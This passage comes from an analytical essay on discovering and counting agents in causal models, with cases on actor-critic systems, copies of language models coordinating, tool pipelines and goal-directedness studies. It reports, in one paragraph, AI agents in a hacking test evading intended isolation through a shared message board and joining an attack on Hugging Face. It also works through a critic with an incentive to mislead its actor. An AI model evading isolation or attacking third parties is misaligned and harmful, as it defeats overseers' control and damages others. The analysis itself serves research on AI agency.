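When the algorithm cuts the first choice off from its effects, the rule still responds to the utility, because the second choice still affects how long the journey takes. A terminal edge should disappear after this cut, but this one remains, so the algorithm removes the label. The same thing happens when the algorithm tests the second choice, so it reports no decisions and no agent, even though the robot is choosing its lanes to save time.

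Cutting off both choices at once fixes this. The rule then responds when the choices matter and stops responding when neither does. The driver also passes the revised test. Raising the value of the second exit from 4 to 10 raises his best exit probability from 1/3 to 4/9, so there is a terminal edge from his payoff to his rule.

This repair settles the number of agents before the experiment starts, because drawing a shared node for the decision rule assumes that agents are counted by rule. Both decisions depend on that node, so a utility that influences the rule is connected to both, and Algorithm 2 will always give them the same colour.

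### Same rule or same goal

Counting by rule assigns decisions to one agent if a single rule produces them. Counting by goal assigns them to one agent if they serve the same utility, as Algorithm 2 does when every decision has its own rule. The two methods agree in simple cases but disagree in others.

| Example | Rules | Goals | Counting by rule | Counting by goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent-minded driver | one | one | one agent | one agent |
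| Woman and kitchen robot | separate | one | two agents | one agent |
| Program playing against itself | one | opposed | one agent | two agents |
| Taxi and Alice | separate | different | two agents | two agents |

The program in the third row learns by self-play, in which one policy takes both sides of a game. Arthur Samuel used self-play for checkers in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro later used it for backgammon. If a program plays rock, paper, scissors against itself, and the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1, its best rule is to play each move a third of the time.

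If a win with rock instead gives the winner 2 and the loser −2, the equilibrium shifts to playing paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. A program trained so that each seat tries to win should move towards that rule.

If we draw the shared rule as one node, both seats' payoffs have terminal edges into it, and Algorithm 2 reports one agent that owns both payoffs. Because those payoffs always add up to 0, every rule is equally good for this agent. The model therefore can't explain why the program started playing more paper, a change that a model with two opposed players predicts exactly.

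Counting by rule is still useful for other questions. If engineers fix a flaw in the program's play, the fix changes how it plays in both seats. People need to know the rules to work out which decisions a retraining run or a security hole will affect, though they need to know the goals to predict a game.

Seats can also differ in their goals without being fully opposed. In the game battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different venues. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had two copies of one language model play this and other games. When the copies had the same interests, they tended to settle on the same action, which raised their joint payoff. In games that reward different actions, and for some models in battle of the sexes, they tended to make the same choice and get lower payoffs as a result.

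Even the advantage in games of common interest was fragile. One model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, did well in nearly all types of game with two actions, but in only one type with three.

### Copies of a model with a common reward

When copies of a model share a reward, both ways of counting give one agent, so we would most expect the copies to act as one in this case. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used nine small games, including Cat & Dog, to test whether language models can coordinate without agreeing on anything beforehand.

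Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall. Bob can guess which it is, or decline to guess for a reward of 0.5. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light that Bob sees, at no penalty, or leave it off. She can also remove the wall, for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1.

The light works like the scout's lamp at the bridge. A single agent making both players' decisions would settle on a code and earn 10 every time. Two players without a code would average 0 by guessing, so they should remove the wall and get 10 − 5 = 5.

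When one model played both seats in separate calls, GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 over 100 games and ended with a reward of 0 or less in 9% of them. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 and ended with 0 or less in 53%. The prompts asked the models to play in a way that would work with independently developed partners, so a reasonable target was 5, not 10. Both models had high failure rates in seven of the nine games tested.

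Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical instance of themselves. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise switched on the light whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Knowing about the partner should have helped, since a model that always finds the same code natural can rely on its copy to find it natural too. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception even without being told about its partner, because it consistently used "light on" for the cat, so one instance could understand another's signal.

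The researchers also asked models to write a single program that played both roles, which allows a direct comparison between one shared draw and separate draws from the same model. The table's middle column pairs two programs that one model wrote independently, and the last column pairs programs by different models.

| Model that wrote the programs | One program in both seats | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
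|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

When one program plays both seats, it uses the same code in each, so it nearly always earns close to 10. Two programs by the same model may use opposite codes. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 lost almost no points because they wrote compatible programs nearly every time, while the other three models lost many. The middle column rests on only three pairs of programs per model, so the individual scores are rough, but the fall in the average is large. Two programs from the same model had to settle on the same code to act as one agent.

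The problem persists in newer models. Hayler and colleagues measured how often models playing Alice removed the wall at different levels of reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 0% at low effort to 74% at high effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rose only from 6% to 11%.

A shared instruction worked better than shared weights. When the prompt told the models to avoid any signal whose meaning could just as well be reversed, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast both scored exactly 5 in every game of Cat & Dog, which is half of what a single agent would have earned.

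In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another during a hacking test found a way to communicate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them used a shared message board and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. One internal model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026). Counting one agent per decision rule would therefore give very few agents, yet some 500 of those on the board took no part in the attack.

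## How the choice of variables changes the count

The modeller has to choose which variables to include in the graph before any experiment starts. Another modeller could choose different ones for the same system and count a different number of agents. We therefore check a first grouping by changing the level of detail (how finely the graph divides the system into variables) and seeing whether the number of agents stays the same.

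In the mouse-on-ice example, leaving out either the square where the mouse ends up or the cheese doesn't change the count. If we leave out the square, the mouse's choice still responds to where the cheese is. If we leave out the cheese, the mouse's choice still responds to the ice, because a mouse that usually slides the wrong way should aim the wrong way. The algorithm then labels the square a utility, because it is the last variable in the graph, but still finds one agent with one decision.

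### An actor and a critic

The number does not hold for actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. One component, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring. Another, the actor, learns to take the action that the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system that makes a single move, with six variables:

- Q, the critic's estimates, one for each action.
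- A, the action that the actor takes.
- S, the state that the action leads to.
- R, the reward that the state brings.
- Y, the critic's estimate for the action taken, which is the actor's utility.
- W = −(R − Y)², the critic's utility, which is highest when the estimate matches the reward.

Suppose a robot can go left, to a room with a reward of 0.2, or right, to a room with a reward of 0.7. The critic learns the estimates (0.2, 0.7), and the actor learns to go right. The estimates shape the actor's rule during training, but the actor doesn't look them up before it moves.

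The experimenter now swaps the rooms permanently, so that going left gives a reward of 0.7 and going right gives 0.2, and lets one component adapt at a time. If the critic's rule stays fixed, the actor's utility is still 0.7 for going right and 0.2 for going left, so the actor keeps going right and gets a reward of 0.2.

If the actor's rule stays fixed at going right, a critic that kept estimating 0.7 would have a utility of −(0.2 − 0.7)² = −0.25. Lowering the estimate to 0.2 raises this to 0, so the critic adapts. An arrow therefore runs from the state's mechanism to the critic's rule, but not to the actor's. When both components can adapt, the actor eventually switches to left, provided it tries left often enough for the critic to learn the reward for going there. Even then, the swap affects the actor's rule only through the critic's.

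The terminal edges come from the utilities. If engineers reverse the actor's utility, the actor goes left even if the critic's rule stays fixed. If they reward the critic for being wrong, its estimates change even if the actor's rule stays fixed. The critic responds to the state only because the state affects its accuracy, so the edge from the state to the critic is not terminal. Terminal edges join A to Y and Q to W, and no terminal edge joins the two pairs, so Algorithm 2 identifies two agents.

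If we leave Q, Y and W out of the graph, only A → S → R remains. The experimenter can no longer hold the critic fixed, because the critic is now part of the process that produces the actor's rule. When the rooms swap, the actor switches from right to left, so it now responds directly to the reward. Since R has nothing after it in the graph, the algorithm labels it a utility and reports one agent, even though the software has not changed.

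A third list of variables gives no agents at all. Suppose the modeller keeps the estimates, the action, the state and the reward but leaves out the two utilities. This is a natural list, since an engineer could read all four from the system's logs. Applying the algorithms by hand gives these results:

- The actor doesn't respond to the swap, because the experimenter holds the critic's rule fixed.
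- The actor does respond to the critic's rule, but it would go on doing so even if both directions led to the same room. That edge is not terminal.
- The critic responds to the swap, but its estimates directly affect nothing else in this graph. Like the recommender's click predictor, it keeps responding when there is nothing left to cut, so its edges are not terminal either.

In the comments on the post by Kenton and colleagues, a reader asked how much work the method takes, and Kenton suggested merging variables. He expected this to preserve the presence of agents, though not their exact number, but he had no results. The four-variable list suggests that leaving variables out may hide even the presence of agents. The problem is that the list keeps the critic's estimates but drops the reasons for them, so the reward can affect the actor's rule only through a component that the experimenter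 has fixed.

### Christiano's objection

Analysts use these graphs to work out what a system has reason to influence, so a wrong graph can lead to a wrong conclusion about safety. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when it can influence its utility through that variable. The variable must lie on a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility. For a recommender that maximises actual clicks, such a path runs through the user's opinions, so the graph allows an incentive to change them.

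Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned how reliable this kind of analysis is in a private 2019 exchange that Kenton and colleagues report. He had in mind an apparently reasonable graph of an actor-critic system in which the critic is the only agent and the actor's move is a chance node. The critic's estimates affect its utility only through Y, and neither the state nor the reward is on that path, so the analysis implies that the system has no incentive to influence either. Yet the trained robot goes to whichever room yields 0.7, and it changes direction when the rooms are swapped.

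Kenton and colleagues reply that the graph is wrong. Their algorithms would label the actor's move a decision and Y its utility, which makes two agents, and the incentive test applies only to graphs with one agent. They say that someone would need to develop a test for several agents that captures the joint influence of actor and critic. They add that the graph A → S → R is accurate, though less detailed, and shows the expected incentive to influence both the state and the reward.

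The reply explains the mistake, but the detailed graph can still mislead an analyst who applies the path test to each of the two agents separately. The actor's move affects its utility Y directly, and the critic's estimates affect its utility W through Y, so neither path passes through the state. The only path through the state runs from the actor's decision to the critic's utility. Each agent would therefore appear to have no interest in the rooms, although together they steer the robot towards the better one. Here the test correctly detects that interest in the graph with fewer variables.

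The analysis changes again if the actor looks up the estimates before it moves, which adds an arrow from Q to A. A path then leads from the critic's decision through the state to its own utility. Suppose also that each room gives a reward of 1 at random, the left room 20% of the time and the right room 70%. Even with perfect estimates, the critic's average squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on the left and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on the right. An ideal critic would therefore report something like (0.2, 0.1) to send the robot left, where rewards are easier to predict. There are still two agents, but the critic now has a reason to mislead the actor.

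Leventov also counted one agent, but for a different reason. In his comments on the post by Kenton and colleagues, he modelled a textbook version of the design and treated the critic's estimates and the actor's policy as parts of a single mechanism behind the actor's move. On this view, nobody can hold the critic's rule fixed while the actor adapts. Whether that is reasonable depends on the software. An engineer can freeze one and train the other if actor and critic have separate parameters, but not if they share all their parameters, so only in the first case does a count of two agents correspond to an experiment she could run.

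### The thermometer

Changing the variables can also change what a node is without changing the number of agents. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines the thermometer, which determines whether the reading is correct. Suppose the customers switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the designer knows about it.

| Variables drawn | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
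|---|---|---|---|
| All three | decision | chance | utility |
| Thermometer and reading | left out | decision | utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | decision | utility | left out |

If the graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the reading, a new scale changes the blueprint but not the thermometer's mechanism, which is the way the factory turns a blueprint into an instrument. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism determines which thermometers get made, and this does change with the scale. Kenton and colleagues see no contradiction, because the same name refers to different mechanisms in the two graphs. If the modeller leaves out the reading, the designer appears to want a particular kind of thermometer for its own sake.

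Their general rule is that when a utility is left out of the graph, its parents become utilities, and when a decision is left out, its children become decisions. The rule doesn't always hold. In the robot's four-variable graph, the reward is a parent of the missing W, but it doesn't become a utility because no terminal edge leaves it.

All three versions of the thermometer contain one agent, because only the designer adapts and the designer has one aim. Leaving the critic out of the actor-critic graph reduces the count from two to one, because the critic adapts to serve its own utility. This suggests that a modeller checking a count should ask whether any variable left out of the graph represents something that learns, and what it learns to do.

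### Merging rounds of a repeated game

The bandit example in the appendix to Kenton and colleagues' paper shows that merging variables can create an agent. Suppose, for example, that a program chooses between two options in each of two rounds. It starts with option 1, keeps it if the reward is at least 0.5, and otherwise switches to option 2. If option 1 gives a reward of 0.2 and option 2 gives 0.7, the program gets 0.2 in the first round, switches, and gets 0.7 in the second.

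A graph of both rounds has an arrow from the first reward into the rule for round two, so Algorithm 1 reports an error.

Leaving out the first choice and the first reward removes the error but doesn't yet produce an agent. The second choice affects only the second reward. If the experimenter swaps the payoffs only in round two, the program still switches to option 2 because of what it learned in round one, and earns 0.2.

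Kenton and colleagues then merge the two reward mechanisms into one, and do the same with the two decision rules. Setting a merged mechanism sets it in both rounds, while measuring it means looking at round two. Swapping the payoffs now gives option 1 the 0.7 payoff from the start, so the program stays with it. Its round-two choice changes from option 2 to option 1, the edge from the reward is terminal, and Algorithm 2 finds one agent.

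The merging assumes that payoffs last from one round to the next. If they changed at random between rounds, the program could learn nothing useful about round two from its earnings in round one, and switching would not help it. The merged graph would then represent the program as pursuing a reward that it had no means of pursuing.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that dependence of this kind is unavoidable. They start from a definition of agency by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, under which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to that goal. Abel and colleagues claim that nobody can test for any of these without first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. They call the four choices together a reference frame. Each can change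 the verdict on the robot:

- **The boundary.** Around the actor alone, the critic belongs to the environment and the goal is a high rating. Around both components, the goal is the reward.
- **The variables used to find the source of an action.** The three lists above give two agents, one agent and none.
- **Which goals count as meaningful.** Somebody who thinks that accurate prediction is no goal at all would drop the critic and keep the actor.
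- **Which changes count as adaptation.** If training has ended, neither component changes its rule when the rooms swap. An observer who counts only changes of rule would find no agent.

For the second of these, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, and Jonathan Richens is a coauthor of both papers. Abel and colleagues claim that in some cases an agent appears under one plausible list of variables but not under another. The four-variable list is an example of this. The thermometer and the original actor-critic example are not, because every accurate graph of them contains at least one agent. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention Dennett's suggestion to ask which description is most useful.

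Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object in a footnote that this makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They propose looking inside the system instead. Class I systems map inputs to outputs without memory, Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems change their rules through their own activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III is not sufficient for agency.

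The robot's software belongs to Class III during training but not afterward. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't determine whether the robot contains one agent or two, and it still requires a boundary. The actor's rule changes because of signals from the critic, so if the boundary encloses only the actor, it is unclear whether the change results from the system's own activity. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries are fuzzy, especially when one system sits inside another. Their examples also show the difficulty, since they put classic on/off thermostats in Class I but bang-bang thermostats, which also switch a heater fully on or off, in Class II.

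Another problem with the objection is that a count can be relative to a frame without being up to the observer. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and anyone can measure both. Similarly, anyone who fixes the critic's estimates at (0.2, 0.7) and swaps the rooms will see the robot keep going right. Abel and colleagues are correct that every count of agents depends on a frame, but each count can still be right or wrong.

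*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes a similar position but is stricter about comparisons. It defines an agent relative to several declared choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look, and it compares systems only when those choices match. If a company logged its critic's estimates one year and stopped the next, its auditors could report two agents and then one, even though the software hadn't changed.

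### Discovering agents or describing models

In the forum thread under the post by Kenton and colleagues, Leventov disputed what the experiment measures. He argued that they switch between a mathematical model, where every mechanism can be set, and the real world, where many cannot. If nobody can intervene on a mechanism, and we know it only through the variable it governs, he thinks it is a product of the modeller's imagination. He would also reverse some of the arrows. The mouse learns how icy the floor is by slipping on it, so he would draw the arrow from its position to its belief about the ice.

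Kenton and colleagues partly anticipate this by advising modellers to include a variable only if it is clear how to measure it and how to set it. They apply the same rule to mechanisms. Software like the robot's can meet that standard, since an engineer can swap the rooms, overwrite the critic's estimates, freeze the actor, or rewrite the formula for either utility. Leventov's objection has little force against such software, but more where the mechanism is somebody's habits or opinions.

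Carey's doubt is harder to answer. He commented on the same post by Kenton and colleagues that the definition mostly makes clear how hard it is to identify agents, and that the paper doesn't supply a full procedure. In the actor-critic case, the experiment can't settle whether the critic's estimates are a policy of their own or part of the actor's, because the modeller decides that by drawing the graph. Once the graph is drawn, the experiment can show which components respond to what. Kenton and colleagues are more careful in the abstract of the journal version, where they write of discovering "the presence of agents" instead of "agents", as in the original abstract.

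### What to report

A count of agents means little without the choices behind it, so a modeller should report the variables, the boundary around each component, the adaptation channel (how the system learned about each change) and the count at every level of detail that the modeller tried. For the robot, the report could look like this:

| Variables drawn | Boundary | Adaptation channel | Agents |
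|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates, action, state, reward and both utilities | Around each component | Further training, one component at a time | 2 |
| Action, state, reward | Around both together | Further training of the whole system | 1 |
| Estimates, action, state, reward | Around each component | Further training, one component at a time | 0 |
| Action, state, reward | Around both together | None, because training has ended | 0 |

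The third row is a warning about the list of variables, since the components it describes are the same ones as in the first.

When the counts differ, the purpose of the analysis should decide which one to use. An auditor who wants to know whether the robot will steer towards particular rooms needs the graph with one agent, while an engineer worried about a faulty critic needs the graph with two. If a bug changed the critic's estimates to (0.9, 0.2) while the rooms still gave rewards of 0.2 and 0.7, the actor would learn to go left and receive 0.2. The graph with one agent has no node for the faulty critic.

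## Counting agents when a model uses tools

The robot's actor and critic learned inside one program, but in the boiler search, the language model and the ranking tool may come from different companies, which train them to do different things. The number of agents the method finds then depends largely on what the tool's maker trained it on.

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A language model, M, sends the user's question to a general source or a specialist one. A ranking tool, T, puts the results in an ordinary order or in a sponsored order, which moves advertisers' pages to the top. Neither component sees the other's choice. The chances that the user ends up satisfied are:

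| | Ordinary order | Sponsored order |
|---|---|---|
| General source | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Specialist source | 0.8 | 0.5 |

M scores 1 if the user is satisfied and 0 otherwise, so it picks the specialist source, which does better in either order.

To test what M responds to, the experimenter holds T at the ordinary order and reverses the score, so that an unsatisfied user now gives a score of 1. The specialist source is then worth 0.2 and the general source 0.4, so M switches to the general source. The score affects no other variable, so there are no downstream links to cut. If the software sends every question to the same source whatever M picks, M gains nothing by switching and stops responding to the score. The edge from the score to M's rule is therefore terminal, and this holds for every version of T below.

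### A fixed tool and a ranker paid by advertisers

Suppose T is a few lines of code that always use the ordinary order. Changing the score or M's rule doesn't alter the code, so no arrow enters T's mechanism. Algorithm 2 gives M's choice and the score the same colour, leaves T as a chance node, and identifies one agent.

With the numbers above, M picks the specialist source under either order, but an arrow still runs from T's mechanism to M's rule. If the specialist source satisfied only 0.3 of users in the sponsored order, M would choose it when T used the ordinary order (0.8 against 0.6) and the general source when T used the sponsored one (0.4 against 0.3). Algorithm 1 finds this arrow because it tries other settings of the score. Richens and Everitt exclude problems like the original one from their theorem, since we can't learn anything about an agent's surroundings from its choices if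 its best choice never depends on them.

The count of one covers T's code but not the company that makes it. If the company would rewrite the code on learning that advertisers pay well, then T and the company together adapt, and an experimenter who allowed time for the rewrite would find a second agent.

Now suppose engineers train T on advertising income. T earns 0.2 for each sponsored order and nothing for an ordinary one, so it always uses the sponsored order, and half of the users are satisfied. The experimenter holds M fixed and replaces the payment with a charge of 0.2. When the engineers retrain T, it switches to the ordinary order. Reversing the satisfaction score has no effect on T, and changing the payment has no effect on M as long as T's rule stays fixed. One terminal edge runs from the score to M's rule and another from the income to T's rule. The two edges are not connected,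 so Algorithm 2 identifies two agents.

T's rule has to stay fixed while the payment changes, for the same reason as with the components that chose A or B. Take the version where the specialist source satisfies only 0.3 of users in the sponsored order. If T's rule could change with the payment, T would switch to the ordinary order and M would then pick the specialist source, even though M earns nothing from advertising.

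Two agents is the most trustworthy answer in this example, because the experimenter can change either payoff without changing the other. The count does depend on the adaptation channel. An operator can describe a payoff change in M's prompt, but T may adapt only through retraining. If nobody retrains T, it keeps using the sponsored order after the payment has become a charge, just as fixed code would. The count then falls to one, even though T's ranking still comes from training on advertising income. A report on a model and its tools therefore needs to name a channel for each component.

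T's training objective also matters. If engineers instead fitted T to past data to predict which pages people click, its rule would change with people's clicking habits. But T would receive no terminal edge, like the recommender's click predictor, so the method would not count it as an agent.

### Rankers that share the model's score

If engineers train T on the same satisfaction score as M, T learns the ordinary order. When the experimenter reverses the score and holds M at the specialist source, the ordinary order is worth 0.2 and the sponsored order 0.5, so T switches to the sponsored order. Terminal edges now run from the score to both rules, and Algorithm 2 identifies one agent.

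This answer deserves less trust because the method gives it whether one company trains the components together or two companies train them separately on the same ratings. The same problem arose in the example of the woman and the kitchen robot. If T receives the ratings through its own software, an engineer can change T's reward alone, and the method can then distinguish the two agents.

Alternatively, the experimenter can let both rules adapt at once. Suppose M and T have settled on the specialist source and the ordinary order, which give a satisfaction rate of 0.8. Users' tastes then change, and the rate for a sponsored list of general pages rises from 0.4 to 0.9. An agent that chose both rules together would switch to that list, but two components that adapt separately can stay at 0.8, because M would get only 0.6 by switching alone and T only 0.5.

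Engineers train the last version of T on satisfaction plus an advertising payment of 0.2 for each sponsored order. When M chooses the specialist source, the ordinary order is worth 0.8 and the sponsored order is worth 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so T uses the ordinary order. If advertisers raise the payment to 0.4, the sponsored order is worth 0.9 and T switches to it, but M still chooses the specialist source.

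T also responds to M's rule. With a payment of 0.25, the sponsored order is worth 0.65 against 0.6 for the alternative if M uses the general source, but 0.75 against 0.8 if M uses the specialist one. The arrow for this response is not terminal, so it does not affect the grouping.

| What T is | Score → M's rule | Score → T's rule | Payment → T's rule | Payment → M's rule | Agents reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
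| Fixed code | terminal | none | no payment | no payment | 1 |
| Trained on advertising income | terminal | none | terminal | none | 2 |
| Trained on the satisfaction score | terminal | terminal | no payment | no payment | 1 |
| Trained on satisfaction plus payment | terminal | terminal | terminal | none | 1 |

In the last row, T's two aims connect M to advertising, just as the manager's budget connected the sales and support teams. The graph gives M and the advertising payment the same colour, although M ignores the payment. This is the least trustworthy answer, because anyone who relied on it would expect M to consider advertisers when choosing sources.

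M's failure to respond to the payment is weak evidence that it doesn't value advertising income. M's choice of source doesn't affect the payment, so even a model that valued the income would have had no reason to change its choice. The experimenter can test this by having advertisers pay the 0.4 only when the sponsored pages come from the general source. With T held at the sponsored order, an agent that valued both payoffs would then choose the general source, which is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, over the specialist source, which is worth 0.5. If M still chooses the specialist source, it doesn't value the payment.

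Algorithm 3 can then detect the error. Given the merged graph with the new arrow from M's choice to the payment, it predicts a terminal edge from the payment to M's rule, but the experiment shows no such edge. The new deal gives the payment an extra parent, which goes beyond the interventions that Kenton and colleagues assume. Moving the flat above the bakery is a similar change, but making such a change in software may take only a few lines of code.

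### A second model as a tool

A tool can be a language model. Suppose M asks a helper model to summarise the search results and tells it whether to write a short or a long summary. A short summary satisfies 80% of users and a long one 50%. The helper's developers have trained it to follow instructions, and it scores 1 whenever the length matches the instruction.

The experimenter fixes M's instruction at "short" and then permanently swaps the users' tastes, so that long summaries satisfy 80% and short ones 50%. The helper keeps writing short summaries, even if somebody tells it about the swap, because they still match the instruction. If M had been free to adapt, it would have asked for a long summary and received one, and the experimenter might have concluded that the helper was trying to satisfy the users.

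Next, the developers reverse the helper's reward, so that it earns 1 for a mismatch. After retraining, the helper writes a long summary when M asks for a short one. A terminal edge therefore runs from the match to the helper's rule, and another runs from user satisfaction to M's rule. The method finds two agents, and the helper's goal is to follow instructions. M also responds to the helper's rule, because if the helper does the opposite of what M asks, M should ask for the opposite of the length it needs. But M would stop responding if the summary no longer affected the user, so the edge from the helper's rule to M's rule is not terminal.

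The second experiment is essential because the first gives the same result whether a helper that ignores the users' tastes is following instructions or is a fixed program with no goal. A modeller who left the match out of the graph, or who included it but tested the helper without retraining it, would find no terminal edge into the helper's rule and would count M as the only agent. The critic's missing utility had a similar effect on the robot.

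If the helper did switch to long summaries against its instructions, the satisfaction score would connect it to M, and the method would count the two as one agent. The same doubts would apply as for the ranker that shares M's score. If M and the helper are two calls to the same model, retraining changes both rules together, so the experimenter can't hold one fixed while the other adapts.

### Local and shared rewards in real pipelines

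Engineers often have to decide whether the components of a pipeline should learn from one shared reward or from rewards of their own. Running a whole pipeline to score every small adjustment is expensive. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, therefore give each component a local reward that a language model learns to predict. To train the local reward for one component, they:

1. run the pipeline up to that component and sample two possible outputs from it;
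2. run the rest of the pipeline several times on each output and average the shared reward;
3. train the local reward to rate the better output higher.

The method then adjusts the component to raise its local reward, and keeps the adjustment only if the shared reward also improves on a small validation set. On five pipelines, including one for product recommendation and one for medical analysis, it beat strong alternatives by 11.92% on average and was the only method tested that improved all five.

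They measured performance, not agency, but the graph for such a pipeline is easy to work out. No component responds if the experimenter changes the shared reward while holding the local rewards fixed, and changing one local reward affects only its own component. Algorithm 2 would therefore give every component its own colour, and it would find even more agents if the graph included the prediction error that each local reward learns to reduce. If we leave out the local rewards, every component responds to the shared reward and the count falls to one, as it did when we left out the robot's critic.

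The larger count points to a weakness, even in a pipeline built for one purpose. Suppose the search pipeline has local rewards, and a sponsored list of general pages satisfies 0.9 of users. While T uses the ordinary order, M's local reward is higher for the specialist source, at 0.8 against 0.6. If engineers switch T to the sponsored order, the general source becomes the better choice, at 0.9 against 0.5, but M keeps picking the specialist source until M's local reward reflects the change. Wu and colleagues describe this problem and refresh the local rewards with a small batch of new data after every change.

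The convergence theorem also guarantees only that the pipeline reaches a point where no component can raise the shared reward by changing alone. The specialist source with the ordinary order is such a point. Its reward is 0.8, even though changing both components would give 0.9. A pipeline whose engineers tune one component at a time can therefore get stuck at 0.8, as two strangers with a common payoff can.

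### Whether language models respond when consequences change

All of these tests assume that M changes its choice when the consequences change. Two recent studies put a small open-weight language model, gpt-oss-20b, in a maze drawn as text, where it chose one move at a time. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used mazes from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares with different numbers of walls, then rotated, reflected or transposed each maze, or swapped the start and the goal. A rotation changes which move leads towards the goal, so a model with fixed habits would do worse. They found no significant difference on any measure, which suggests that the model chose its moves based on where they led.

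Their experiments with a key are closer to the tests for terminal edges. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. It had largely adapted, but 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, one of which passed the key, the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs.

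Removing the door leaves the key with no effect, so a model that valued the key only as a way through the door should stop responding to it. If the model were still drawn to the key wherever it was placed, Algorithm 1 could draw a terminal edge from the key's mechanism to the model's rule. Algorithm 2 would then label the key a utility, though nothing in the task rewards having it. The attraction might be a goal or a habit left over from training text in which keys matter, and the algorithms would not distinguish the two. The two-route result is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that an indifferent agent never switches without a reason.

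A model may fail to respond because the task is too hard for it. Arghal and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as mazes grew larger and had more walls. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate ability from effort. They ask how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

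In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using measurements that are off by about 10%. Suppose there are three blocks, 6, 8 and 10 cm tall. Two blocks picked at random give 16 cm on average. Suppose also that the model's accuracy when it only has to measure blocks implies that it could reach 17.8 cm. If its towers average 16.9 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.9 − 16) / (17.8 − 16) = 0.5.

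The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building. All eight models are now old. The researchers left out models that reason at length before acting, because these kept making up the environment's replies.

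This matters if M has to discover a change for itself. Suppose the specialist source's pages go out of date, so that the general source becomes the better one. A model that rarely checks would keep using the specialist source, and the experimenter would miss the arrow from the score. The experimenter can avoid this problem by telling M about the change.

Everitt and colleagues also changed how much the goal seemed to matter, which comes closer to changing a utility. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when a system prompt urged it to "really go for it" and worse ones when the prompt said that its answer didn't matter. Even with the encouraging prompt, the model performed far below what its abilities allowed. It therefore responded only partly to the stated value of the goal, and a small experiment could miss a partial response.

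Telling a model about a change doesn't guarantee that it will act on the information. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues recorded 200 runs of gpt-oss-20b, with 3,194 decisions, in a 9 × 9 maze with a key and a locked door. They trained classifiers to read the model's beliefs about the maze from its internal activity, and inferred how much it valued each situation from its choices. The belief-action gap is the value that the model loses by not taking the best action given those beliefs. It averaged 0.467 when they forced the model to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned, though the beliefs they could read became less precise with reasoning.

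In three highlighted cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and walked into it anyway. The model also answered six questions about its situation as it reasoned. In 66 of the 161 times it switched from preferring a best move to preferring a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

Okcu and colleagues show that a model can have the relevant facts and still choose badly, so a failure to adapt doesn't prove that M lacks the goal. Their study doesn't test adaptation directly, because they didn't change what the moves led to.

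A response can also mislead. In 396 pairs of decisions, researchers placed the model's reasoning from one decision after the prompt for the other. The model gave the move that suited the borrowed reasoning a probability of 60–67%, and the move it had originally made in the current maze only 13–17%. The researchers also added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time if it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed its preference in 9.6% of cases.

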